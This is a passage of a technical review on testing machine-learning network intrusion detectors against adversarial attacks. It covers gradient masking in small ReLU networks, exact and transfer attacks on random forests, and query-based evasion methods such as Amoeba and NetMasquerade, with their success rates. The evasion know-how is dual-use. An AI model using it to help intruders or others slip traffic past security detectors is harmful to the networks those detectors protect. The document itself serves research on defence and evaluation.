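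The PGD attack was also fairly weak. It took ten steps of ε/10 from the original input, so a byte could change by the full ε only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. The attack also changed payload bytes, which Sadeghzadeh and colleagues rule out because it can break the application. The scores measure how the networks respond to altered input values. Chehade and colleagues ran no black-box attacks.

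### The "no-defense defense"

elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 study draws a stronger conclusion from gradient tests, namely that a well-chosen small network can replace adversarial training. It grew out of a smaller experiment. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors with one to five hidden layers on 78 traffic features and attacked them with FGSM. At ε = 0.1, recall on malicious flows fell from 100% to 70% with one hidden layer and from 99.9% to zero with five. The five-layer detector still had an accuracy of 80%, because about four in five test flows were benign and it labelled those correctly. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed that it no longer detected any attacks.

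Extra depth did not cause the same harm on images of handwritten digits. Even on traffic the pattern had exceptions, as four layers did slightly better than three at the largest budgets.

The 2026 study used a corrected version of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and varied the number of layers, the number of features (from 12 to 123), the activation function and the use of dropout (switching units off at random during training). Across roughly 2,200 configurations, attack success under FGSM, PGD and BIM generally rose with depth and with the number of features. At ε = 0.1 and 0.3, however, models with 12 features were easier to fool than models with 30. ReLU networks were more resistant than networks with the smoother Tanh or ELU functions, and dropout made little difference.

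They then compared their preferred model, which has one hidden layer, 30 features, ReLU units and no explicit defence, with adversarially trained networks that have four or five hidden layers and use all the features. At ε = 0.5, attack success stayed below 0.3 against the small model. It exceeded 0.5 against one deep ReLU network and 0.6 against the other, and approached 1.0 against deep networks with Tanh or ELU. They conclude that simplicity makes a detector inherently robust, and more so than adversarial training does.

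### Does ReLU resist the attack or hide the way?

elShehaby and Matrawy's own explanation for ReLU's advantage is gradient masking: while a unit is off, the attack gets no gradient from it. This explains why a gradient attack might fail, but it gives no reason to think that adversarial inputs are rarer.

A detector with a single ReLU unit shows the difference. Its score is 1 − 10 · max(0, x − 0.3), where a positive score means "malicious". The flow starts at x = 0, and the attack can change x by up to 0.5. The unit is off at x = 0, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and BIM leave the flow unchanged, even though it would pass as benign at x = 0.5, where the score is −1. PGD starts from a random point between −0.5 and 0.5. On average, one start in five lands above 0.3, where the unit is on and the gradient points towards benign scores. Measured robustness therefore depends on how many starts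 the tester allows. The 2026 paper does not report how many steps or starts its attacks used.

Real detectors have many units, which are unlikely to all be off at once. PGD cut the accuracy of one of Chehade and colleagues' networks, which also used ReLU, to 23%. In elShehaby and Matrawy's results, the iterative attacks generally beat FGSM and larger budgets did more damage, which is consistent with the gradients being at least partly useful. The attacks also made the shallow model much less confident, even when its prediction didn't change. Masking may therefore account for all of ReLU's advantage or only some of it. Given the loss of confidence, some flows may have stopped just short of the decision boundary, which is a reason to try a stronger attack.

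Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, attacked five neural models on botnet traffic with gradient methods and a gradient-free genetic search. None of the gradient attacks lowered any model's accuracy. The genetic search cut one model's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%, and with ten times as many iterations it cut the second to zero as well. Two of the five models withstood every attack.

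Gradient methods may have struggled on the botnet data because of its constraints rather than because of masking. The data came with 360 constraints on how features relate to one another, and an input that broke any of them counted as a failed attack. Either way, a model with no robustness to the search would have scored 96.1% on a gradient-only test.

### Thirty features against 123

Even if every gradient were reliable, the comparison with adversarial training would be hard to interpret, because the models differ in depth and number of features as well as in training. At ε = 0.5, the largest L2 change is 0.5 × √30 ≈ 2.7 for the small model and 0.5 × √123 ≈ 5.5 for the wide ones. Lowering ε to about 0.25 for the wide models would make these limits equal.

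Extra features give an attacker more to work with in feature space, where the attack can change each number separately. But the features all come from the same packets. An intruder who delays one packet changes the average gap between packets, the longest gap and the flow's duration together. Adding another timing statistic to the detector gives the intruder no more control over the traffic, and it might even reveal a change that the other features don't. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that traffic features are highly correlated, but their attacks don't account for this.

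The adversarially trained networks may also have been weakly defended. The paper doesn't state which attack or budget they were trained on, and robustness can fall quickly beyond the training budget. Chehade and colleagues trained at ε = 0.1, and doubling the test budget cut their flat model's accuracy under PGD from 93.20% to 78.27%. The effect of adversarial training also depends on the model. On the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues found that it raised one model's accuracy under their combined attack from 40.8% to 94.0%, but left another with 0.2% accuracy on unaltered flows.

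The detectors also had different false-alarm rates. Before any attack or adversarial training, about 9 in 1,000 alarms from the one-layer, 30-feature model were false, compared with about 4 for the five-layer model on all features and fewer than 1 for the four-layer model. All three rates are low, but the difference slightly favours the small model.

A fairer experiment would train shallow and deep networks on both 30 and 123 features, with and without adversarial training, and compare them at the same budgets and false-alarm rates. It would also repeat each training run from several random starting points. The confidence intervals in the 2026 study pool different depths, budgets and feature counts, so they don't show how much one design varies between runs.

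### The reply that attackers have no gradients

elShehaby and Matrawy accept that their threat model is unrealistic. Intruders don't have a deployed detector's weights and usually can't query it, they write, and they cite earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. They regard this as a point in their favour. If the small model holds up against an attacker with full knowledge, it should do even better against a realistic one.

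The test covered only three algorithms, all of which depend on gradients, so its results don't extend to everything a fully informed attacker could do. Gradient masking hinders only attackers who use gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy consider these the attackers a real network is least likely to meet. They consider blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, more practical, but they didn't test them. If they are right about which attacks are realistic, the gradient results have little bearing on the attacks a real network is likely to face.

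*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a similar explanation from the developers of Sabre, an image defence, who said they had left out gradient-free attacks and random noise because their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. A threat model can reasonably limit what an attacker knows or may change, but it makes little sense to limit which algorithm an attacker who has the model's weights can run.

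Some of the 2026 findings don't depend on this dispute. Thirty features were enough for near-perfect detection on this dataset, and the small model trained in about 8 seconds, while the deepest took over 30. These gradient attacks, as configured, also flipped fewer labels on the small model. The claims of inherent robustness and of superiority to adversarial training need more evidence.

### A test that could decide

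The easiest next step is to attack the same small model without gradients, using random sampling and a search guided by the model's scores. A tester could also compute gradients on a copy that replaces ReLU with a smooth function, then try the resulting adversarial examples on the original model. If any of these attacks raised the success rate at ε = 0.5 well above 0.3, gradient masking would explain much of the low original success rate. Even if they all failed, a better attack might still exist.

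A tester may be able to check the small model exactly. A one-layer ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and a program called a verifier can search them for any change within the budget that flips the label. It returns either such a change or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou always reached an answer on networks with one layer of ten ReLU units. The one-layer detector in elShehaby and Matrawy's 2025 study had 64 units, so it is harder to verify, but it is still small. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, by Flood, Casadio and colleagues, applies verification to neural intrusion detectors.

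For each flow that the small model detects, the verifier would determine whether any change within ε = 0.5 makes the model classify it as benign. If the share of flows with such a change were close to the success rate of the gradient attacks, the robustness would be real within that budget, regardless of how ReLU affects the gradients. If the share were near 100%, the attacks would have missed most of the weaknesses. The deep networks would be much harder to verify, so a full comparison with adversarial training might have to rely on strong attacks for them.

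## Transfer attacks and models without gradients: two studies that disagree about random forests

FGSM and PGD follow gradients, so they can't directly attack a random forest, which has none. Forests and other tree models are common in intrusion detection, so testers need another way to attack them. Two studies from 2026 tested forests with other attacks and got opposite results. In one, a forest lost 73 points of accuracy at ε = 0.01. In the other, a forest still detected 99.8% of altered malicious flows at ε = 0.5. The studies used different data, attacks and scales for ε, which may explain the whole disagreement.

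### Why trees have no useful gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether the mean gap between packets is below 0.35. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a number. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, treat random forests and boosted trees (trees trained in sequence, each correcting the ones before it) as models that add up one leaf value from each tree and compare the total with a threshold.

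Like the output of the one-feature detector described earlier, this total changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient doesn't show how close the nearest threshold is.

### Three ways to attack a tree model

The method that takes the least work is a transfer attack, usually with a neural network as the surrogate. If the attack fails, the forest may be robust, or the two models may have different weaknesses.

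A tester can also query the forest itself. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses a score-based attack called SimBA. It visits the features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by the full budget, and keeps the change if the attack score falls. SimBA can jump over a narrow interval between two thresholds, so Zaro adds a search that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values on either side of each.

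Both searches change one feature at a time, so they can miss evasions that require changing two features together. Suppose a tree labels a flow benign only if its mean gap is at least 0.35 and its mean packet size, on a rescaled axis, is at least 0.60. A malicious flow starts at 0.30 and 0.50. Changing either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, so a search that keeps only helpful changes makes no progress, even though raising both features to their thresholds would get the flow labelled benign.

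Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this problem by writing evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1:

$$\min_{p,\,l}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i l_i \le 0, \quad \sum_{i \in T} l_i = 1 \text{ for every tree } T, \quad p_1 \le \dots \le p_K$$

Here d is the size of the change from x to x′, vᵢ is the value in leaf i, and lᵢ is 1 if the altered flow ends at that leaf. The first constraint requires the total to be on the benign side, and the second requires the flow to end at exactly one leaf in each tree. The variable pₖ is 1 if a feature is below its k-th threshold. The last constraint keeps these answers consistent, because a gap below 0.35 is also below 0.50. Further constraints tie each leaf to the answers that lead to it.

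In the toy example, the solver would return a gap of 0.35 and a size of 0.60, a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.10. With a budget of 0.05, the solver would report that the program is infeasible, which proves that no evasion exists within that budget. White-box testing is therefore possible even for a model without gradients, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this method the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles.

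The drawback is computing time, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves every case quickly. The solver worked on Kantchelian and colleagues' ordinary forests and boosted trees, but it had not finished after a day on a boosted model that they had hardened against evasion.

### Why attacks transfer, and what makes them fail

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an answer for models that do have gradients. Suppose the attacker computes a small change of L2 length ε on a surrogate. The target's loss then rises by about

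$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\beta$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss and β is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. In a white-box attack the angle is zero. If the target's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a white-box attack with ε = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate whose gradient points along the first feature has a cosine of 3/5, so its attack raises the loss by 0.3. If the two gradients are at right angles, the attack gains nothing.

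A transfer attack can fail because the target has small gradients or because the surrogate's gradients point in a different direction from the target's. It can also fail because the surrogate's loss depends heavily on which examples it was trained on. The attack then exploits a quirk that the target doesn't share. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised versions of a model generally made better surrogates. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as the others.

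Attacks can transfer between models with different architectures. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests attacks on traffic classifiers built on large language models. Attacks computed on logistic regression, a linear model, succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.1% for attacks computed on the boosted-tree program XGBoost.

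The formula doesn't cover a forest, because a forest has no useful gradient. An attack on a forest depends on moving enough features across their thresholds. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated eights from nines by testing whether one pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. They explain that training picks thresholds from values in the data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can get a threshold just above black. Their attack on digits changed almost every pixel, so it was likely to cross a threshold on every path. On Android malware, the attack could change at most 30 of 5,000 features, and the forests were much more robust.

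### A scheme for describing the surrogate

Researchers often say only that the attacker used a surrogate. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) propose stating which of three properties the surrogate shares with the target: dataset source, model architecture and class balance in training (hence DUMB). This gives eight cases, from C1, where all three match, to C8, where none do. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) keeps the balance fixed and uses the four remaining cases.

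Alecci and colleagues tested the scheme on three image tasks, with 24 models for each. Attacks generally did much worse when the architectures differed. In those cases, simple edits that need no model, such as blurring or covering part of the picture, sometimes beat the computed attacks. Members of a rare class were also easier to disguise than members of a common one.

They also report that simple surrogates weren't always the best, and present this as a conflict with Demontis and colleagues. But the two findings can both be true, because the first comes from ranking three different architectures by number of parameters, while Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same algorithm.

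### A stronger attack may transfer worse

PGD usually beats FGSM when both are tested on the model used to compute the attack. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found the reverse when they transferred attacks to a different model. Their target was a random forest that detects malicious Windows programs, and they computed the attacks on a surrogate, a small neural network trained on the forest's labels. FGSM's success rate against the forest peaked at 52.9%, and PGD's at 45.2%. They argue that PGD's repeated steps fit the surrogate's quirks, while FGSM's single step finds a more general direction.

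Both rates include the forest's ordinary mistakes, and its accuracy on unaltered programs was only 88.2%. PGD's changes were also about 21% shorter than FGSM's in L2 length. At ε = 0.10, FGSM leads by 9.2 points, but PGD's changes there are about as long as FGSM's at ε = 0.075. Comparing those two settings cuts the lead to 2.7 points. Matching lengths in the same way does not reduce the lead at the largest budget, so length explains only part of the result.

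The surrogate was only 74% accurate, so PGD could fit many quirks specific to that model. But when Zaro transferred both attacks to a neural intrusion detector at ε = 0.5, PGD did slightly better than FGSM. The detector still caught 75.8% of malicious flows under PGD and 78.9% under FGSM.

### The forest that collapsed

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which Raj, Bastian and colleagues published in June 2026, compares three detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices: a random forest; an LSTM, which is a network designed for sequences; and a model called a CNN, although it has six fully connected layers. The researchers attacked the CNN and LSTM with examples computed from each model's own gradients, and attacked the forest with the examples computed on the CNN.

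| Accuracy | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues call the forest a "false champion" and recommend CNNs. They blame the forest's sharp thresholds, which a small change can cross.

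Under FGSM, the forest probably labelled nearly every flow benign, though the paper doesn't describe the result this way. Its scores barely changed with the budget, with accuracy between 26.6% and 26.8% and an F1 score between 0.112 and 0.116. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of about 0.114.

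### The forest that held

Zaro's November 2026 study tests attacks on two tree models and two neural models, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. The neural models are a one-dimensional CNN and an FT-Transformer, a network that treats each feature as a token. The study sets each detector's alarm threshold to target a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each model still detected at ε = 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

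| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| PGD computed on a surrogate | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| PGD computed on the model itself | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA queries | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Search around the trees' thresholds | 99.3% | 99.2% | – | – |

Zaro also ran the exact search on the tree models, using up to 200 flows from each attack family in each run. At ε = 0.2, the search proved that between 99.8% and 99.9% of flows could not evade the forest. For XGBoost, both bounds round to 100.0%. At ε = 0.5, the range is 98.8% to 99.3% for the forest and 99.3% to 99.7% for XGBoost. In roughly 20,000 searches, the solver confirmed 55 evasions. It left another 49 flows undecided, so the results are ranges.

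These proofs cover every combination of permitted changes, so a stronger attack within the same limits couldn't change the results for the flows tested. But they don't show that every permitted change corresponds to real traffic. Most of the altered flows in the main experiment broke a basic identity, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Repairing those identities after every step made little difference to the forest, which still detected 99.7% under SimBA. On a second dataset, the forest detected at least 99.8% under the tested attacks at budgets up to 0.2.

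The forest was much weaker against types of attack that were missing from its training data. When Zaro removed a whole attack family from training, the forest detected 76.2% of that family's flows on average, and XGBoost detected 40.2%. Robustness to altered versions of known attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model detects new ones, which is the paper's main argument.

### What differs between the two studies

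The two transfer tests look alike under the DUMB scheme. In both, the surrogate and the forest were trained on the same dataset but had different architectures, which is case C3 if the class balance also matched. Yet accuracy fell to about 27% in one test, while detection stayed near 100% in the other. The scheme doesn't record which features an attacker may change or the scale of the budget, and the studies differ on both.

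| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ACI-IoT-2023 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 |
| Labels | 12 | 2 |
| Features | 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp | 82, without flow ID, ports or timestamp |
| Features the attack may change | All 30 | 42 |
| Scaling | Standardised raw values | Logarithm, then standardised |
| Budgets (ε) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Flows altered | Benign and malicious | Malicious only |
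| Attacks on the forest | FGSM and PGD from the CNN | Transfer, queries, threshold search and exact search |
| Metric | Accuracy over all labels | Detection rate, with false positives near 1% |

Neither study tested why they disagree, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The flow ID and timestamp are the most suspicious features. Researchers usually record attacks in sessions, so a forest can learn that flows in a certain period are malicious. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would move each one by up to 14 minutes, which could take a flow out of its session. The flow ID is a code that the preprocessing turned into an arbitrary number. An intruder cannot add 1% of a standard deviation to it, but the attack on Raj and colleagues' models could. Zaro deletes these fields because they can reveal whether a flow is malicious.

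Zaro offers another explanation and says it is unverified. Many of the trees' splits may use features that the attacker can't change, such as the sizes of the server's replies. This would fit Demontis and colleagues' finding that forests fail against attacks that change nearly all of the input but resist those that leave much of it fixed.

The scales also make the budgets hard to compare. Suppose flow durations have a standard deviation of 100 seconds. On Raj and colleagues' scale, ε = 0.01 can add one second, so a flow that lasted one millisecond lasts about a thousand times as long. Zaro's logarithmic scale limits proportional change instead. At ε = 0.5, it multiplies a typical feature by about 5, so the same flow would last about five milliseconds. The smaller ε therefore allows a larger change to short flows, but a smaller change to very long ones.

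The alarm threshold may matter as well. A forest normally outputs the label with the most votes. Zaro's forest instead raises an alarm when a flow's score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of benign flows exceed. If benign flows score low, that threshold can be far below half the votes. An attack might then get most of the trees to vote benign and still trigger the alarm.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) computed eight attacks on one neural network and tried them on 15 models with only two labels, normal and attack. The random forest's recall on attacks fell from 97% to 65%. The second figure pools altered and unaltered attack flows, so recall on the altered ones alone must be lower. Transferred examples can therefore badly degrade a forest with only two labels, which helps to rule out the explanation that a forest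 suffers because it has twelve labels to confuse. Alatawi rescales raw values linearly, as Raj and colleagues do, which is consistent with the explanation based on scale but doesn't establish it.

Rerunning Raj and colleagues' experiment without the flow ID, ports and timestamp would test the first explanation. Applying Zaro's scaling and limits one at a time to the same forest would test the others.

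### When each model faces a different attacker

Raj and colleagues rank the CNN above the forest, but they tested the two models against different attackers. The CNN's attacker knew the model's weights, while the forest's attacker knew only a surrogate. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the forest's setting grey-box.

The CNN is probably more robust than the forest at ε = 0.01, since the forest did worse on an easier test, but the scores don't prove it. Each attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, which is at most 85.4% for the CNN and at most 26.8% for the forest. These figures don't rule out an attack that would push the CNN below the forest. The CNN's headline score of 95.5% comes from the weaker of the two attacks on it.

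Zaro's ranking is better supported because the exact search gives a lower limit on the forest's detection rate. At ε = 0.5, the forest detects at least 98.8% of the sampled flows under any permitted change, while the CNN detects at most 18.7% on its sample, so a better attack on the forest could not reverse the ranking.

Zaro's neural results also show how much the choice of attacker can matter. At ε = 0.5, the CNN detected 75.8% of flows altered using a surrogate model and 22.0% of those altered using its own gradients. The FT-Transformer detected 97.4% and 82.4%, respectively. Testing one network with its own gradients and another by transfer could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

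This may have happened in part of Alatawi's comparison. The surrogate network's recall fell from 92% to 57%, while that of another neural network, with one hidden layer, fell only from 91% to 80%. The second network may be more robust, but it was never tested against an attack computed on its own weights.

Unequally strong attacks can also make trees look worse than they are. Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree models were the easiest to evade on a digit task. They used an exact attack on the trees but gradient descent on a neural network, and gradient descent may have missed the network's nearest evasions. But they also used exact attacks on linear models, and the trees were still easier to evade, so the difference in attacks alone doesn't explain the result.

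### Does passing a white-box test guarantee black-box robustness?

The guarantee that Raj and colleagues draw from their white-box test would hold only for the best possible white-box attack, but they ran FGSM and PGD. The guarantee can't extend to their random forest, because they never ran a white-box attack on it.

Zaro's neural detectors provide a test of the claim. At ε = 0.2, the CNN detected 97.0% of flows under white-box PGD but only 90.9% under SimBA, which uses only the model's output scores. For the FT-Transformer, the figures were 98.7% and 94.6%. Despite having less information, SimBA evaded the CNN about three times as often as PGD did, and the FT-Transformer about four times as often.

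The two attacks ran on different samples, which weakens the comparison. White-box PGD ran on 14,642 malicious flows in each training run, about two thirds of them denial-of-service traffic. SimBA ran on 2,253 flows with a more even mix, in which botnet traffic made up about 10% instead of 1.5%. Zaro reports that the neural detectors were least robust on botnet and web attacks, so the difference in mix could explain some or all of the gap. Running both attacks on the same flows would show how much. Simonetto and colleagues' botnet experiment, in which only the gradient-free search had any effect, is a clearer counterexample.

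## Query-based tests: how much the attacker learns from the classifier's responses

Zaro's SimBA attack uses the model's output scores, but an outsider sending traffic through a network would more plausibly learn only whether the traffic got through. Both settings count as black-box, although an attacker learns much more from a score than from a pass or a block.

The earlier one-feature detector has a threshold of 0.35 on the mean gap between packets. A hard-label attacker who knows only that the threshold lies between 0.20 and 0.40 can query the midpoint and halve the range with each answer. After ten queries, the range is 0.20/2¹⁰, or about 0.0002. If the detector also returned a score that fell linearly with the mean gap and crossed zero at the threshold, the attacker could calculate the threshold from two queries.

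Wrong answers from the classifier increase the number of queries an attacker needs. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten queries have a 40% chance of returning at least one wrong answer. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer cuts that chance to about 7% but triples the number of queries. If 30% of answers are wrong, the majority answer to each query is still wrong 22% of the time. A robustness score therefore depends on the type of answer, the number of queries and the error rate.

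### Amoeba: an answer after every packet

In *Amoeba*, Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) studied users trying to get past a censor. Their attack program chooses packet sizes and delays, and receives a reward when the censor's classifier allows the traffic. Through this reinforcement learning, it gradually learns a policy, a rule for reshaping new flows, without information about the classifier's model or features.

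In Amoeba's threat model, the attacker is a user who knows little about the censor's classifier but learns after every packet whether it would allow the flow so far. The user also controls many machines with different addresses on both sides of the censor's gateway. The tests used six classifiers and traffic from two anti-censorship tools, Tor and V2Ray. Without an attack, every classifier was at least 99% accurate. Amoeba evaded them 94% of the time on average, ranging from 87.5% to 99.4%.

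Each policy took 300,000 queries to train. One test randomly withheld up to 90% of the classifier's answers to measure how much the attack depended on them. With only 30,000 queries answered, the attack's average success rate was 79%. Success fell by an average of 7% against the two tree-based models and 16.5% against the other four. The tree-based models use statistics of the whole flow, so a missing answer about one packet matters less.

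Amoeba did about as well as a white-box attack. Against the three neural networks, its success rate averaged 92.4% over the two datasets, compared with 92.9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients. But Amoeba had no fixed limit on padding or delay, so the similar rates don't show that knowing the weights is useless. Greater freedom to change traffic can make up for knowing less about the model. On Tor traffic, padding was 58% to 65% of the bytes Amoeba sent past the neural networks. NIDSGAN, another white-box attack, couldn't insert packets, and against one of the networks it succeeded only 31% of the time on Tor and 26% on V2Ray.

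### NetMasquerade: one answer per probe

In NetMasquerade, the hard-label attack that Liu and colleagues published in October 2025, the attacker sends a whole flow as each probe and gets one answer back. The attack also uses reinforcement learning, but it adds a second model, trained beforehand on more than a million public flows of ordinary traffic. That model generates realistic values, so the policy mainly has to learn where to make changes. It makes at most ten changes to a flow.

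The main experiment tested 12 kinds of malicious traffic against six detectors, and the attack's average success rate over these 72 combinations was 96.65%. Liu and colleagues count 80 scenarios in all. Eight further tests against a certified defence, where success also stayed high, would account for the difference. The average was highest against Whisper, at 98.8%, and lowest against Kitsune, at 91.8%. The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but the twelve results in its table average 91.8%, which also fits the overall average. The lowest single result was 74.75%, for spam.

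These rates describe the attack after it has finished learning. Liu and colleagues also limited the number of probes in tests on two detectors, with three kinds of traffic each. Against NetBeacon, which runs decision trees on network switches, the attack reached these shares of its final success:

| Probes | Share of final success | Success rate if the final rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35.6% | About 35% |
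| 500 | 70.4% | About 69% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | About 87% |

The last column assumes that the final rate on these three traffic types matches NetBeacon's overall average. On that assumption, a tester who stopped at 200 probes would report that NetBeacon caught about two thirds of the altered flows, while one who stopped at 1,000 would report about one in eight. The attacker usually gained little from further probes after the first 1,000 to 2,000, though spam aimed at a recurrent network (one that reads packets in sequence) could need more.

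### When some answers are wrong

Amoeba's reduced-feedback test only withheld answers, whereas Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade with false ones by corrupting the feedback from Whisper and the recurrent network. With 5% of the feedback wrong, NetMasquerade's success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. In their conference slides, they describe the attack as still highly effective with 15% noise. At 30%, success fell further but did not collapse, and the main effect was slower, less stable learning. They add that longer exploration could recover some of the loss.

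A noise test therefore needs a query budget too. A few false answers may do lasting damage to an attack limited to 200 probes, but an attacker with 20,000 can average many of them out. False answers also harm the defender. When the feedback is whether traffic gets through, the defender can mislead an attacker only by blocking traffic the detector has classified as benign or passing traffic it has classified as malicious.

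Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another defence that randomly changes the model's structure or weights while it is in use, so that the attacker faces many decision boundaries instead of one. The earlier defence that distorts numerical scores would not help here, because this attacker never sees a score.

### What knowing the features is worth

Liu and colleagues also ran four older attacks on the same detectors. One of them, Traffic Manipulator, searches for traffic whose features look benign. It is grey-box only against Kitsune, because it uses Kitsune's feature extractor. The table gives average success rates for Traffic Manipulator and three other attacks. The "random changes" attack alters delays and injects packets without any feedback.

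| Detector | Random changes | Traffic Manipulator | Amoeba | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 41.6% | About 80% | 65.0% | 91.8% |
| Whisper | 52.2% | 58.3% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens | 52.9% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 39.2% | 48.5% | About 85% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent network | 44.9% | 27.0% | 80.3% | 97.8% |
| Network using CICFlowMeter features | 50.3% | 33.7% | 79.7% | 96.3% |

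The two approximate figures follow from NetMasquerade's stated margins over the best older attack.

Traffic Manipulator succeeded about 80% of the time against Kitsune, where it had the right features, and 42% of the time on average against the other detectors, where it didn't. The detectors differ in other ways, but Kitsune doesn't seem to be easier to fool in general, since Amoeba and NetMasquerade both had their lowest success against it and random changes had their second lowest. Only Traffic Manipulator did best against Kitsune, so having the right features is the most likely explanation.

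It is still uncertain how much an attacker gains by using the target detector's own features. Against the other five detectors, Traffic Manipulator's success ranged from below 1% to 98% depending on the malicious traffic, so the wrong features were sometimes good enough. A cleaner experiment would run it twice on each detector, once with that detector's own features and once with another's.

Amoeba's average success rate also depends on how Liu and colleagues counted illegal packets. Amoeba produced packets of illegal sizes for two kinds of traffic aimed at the CICFlowMeter network, and the average counts both as zero. Its success rate over the other ten was 95.6%, close to NetMasquerade's average. The illegal packets are a real failure, but they reflect a limit on where Amoeba can be used rather than better detection.

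### Three ways to count queries

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, tested five attacks from image research against three neural detectors, using 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks worked on one flow at a time, and the attacker saw only whether the detector labelled each flow "malicious" or "benign". The attacker could change 22 of the 65 features, mostly timing ones, by up to 20% each. It made these changes in feature space, with checks to keep related features consistent.

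| Attack | Average success | Average queries per evading flow |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 30.5% | 54,093 |
| Boundary | 30.2% | 29,793 |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9,496 |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 |

The first three succeed almost equally often, but the second needs about 150 times as many queries as the first. A limit of 1,000 queries per flow would probably make little difference to Pointwise but stop most HopSkipJumpAttack runs. A detector tested only with HopSkipJumpAttack under that limit would look robust, even though the limit doesn't remove its weaknesses.

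These query counts are hard to compare with those for Amoeba and NetMasquerade. Pointwise needs about 357 queries for every flow it disguises, so a thousand evading flows require about 357,000. NetMasquerade uses its queries to learn a policy and can then alter new flows without further feedback. The averages for the five attacks also leave out queries used on flows that never evaded detection, which were more than two thirds of the total.

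NetMasquerade evades detection far more often than the five attacks and uses fewer queries overall. This doesn't show that the detectors in its tests are weaker, because NetMasquerade can insert packets, while the five attacks can change each permitted feature by at most 20%.

A claim of robustness to black-box attacks therefore means little unless the tester gives the query budget. The tester should also state whether the budget is per flow or for the whole attack, and whether it includes failures. A curve of success against number of queries, such as the one Liu and colleagues drew for NetMasquerade, is more useful than any single point on it. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, complain that many black-box studies assume unrestricted access to the target's answers. They rate the practical feasibility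 of query-based methods as low, partly because repeated queries are easy to detect.

### Detecting the probing itself

Zhang and colleagues built a defence on that weakness. A query attack usually sends many slightly different versions of the same flow, so the defender can look for a sender whose flows are unusually alike. For each source address, the system stores up to 500 recent flows. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each flow x into a point e(x) and places similar flows close together. The system then computes the average distance from a new flow to its k nearest neighbours:

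$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e(x)-e(x_j)\rVert_2$$

If d(x) is below a threshold, the system treats the flow as part of an attack and can block the address. Zhang and colleagues set k to 200, so the system can't detect an attack before the 201st flow. It detected four of the attacks at the 201st flow and Opt-Attack by the 208th.

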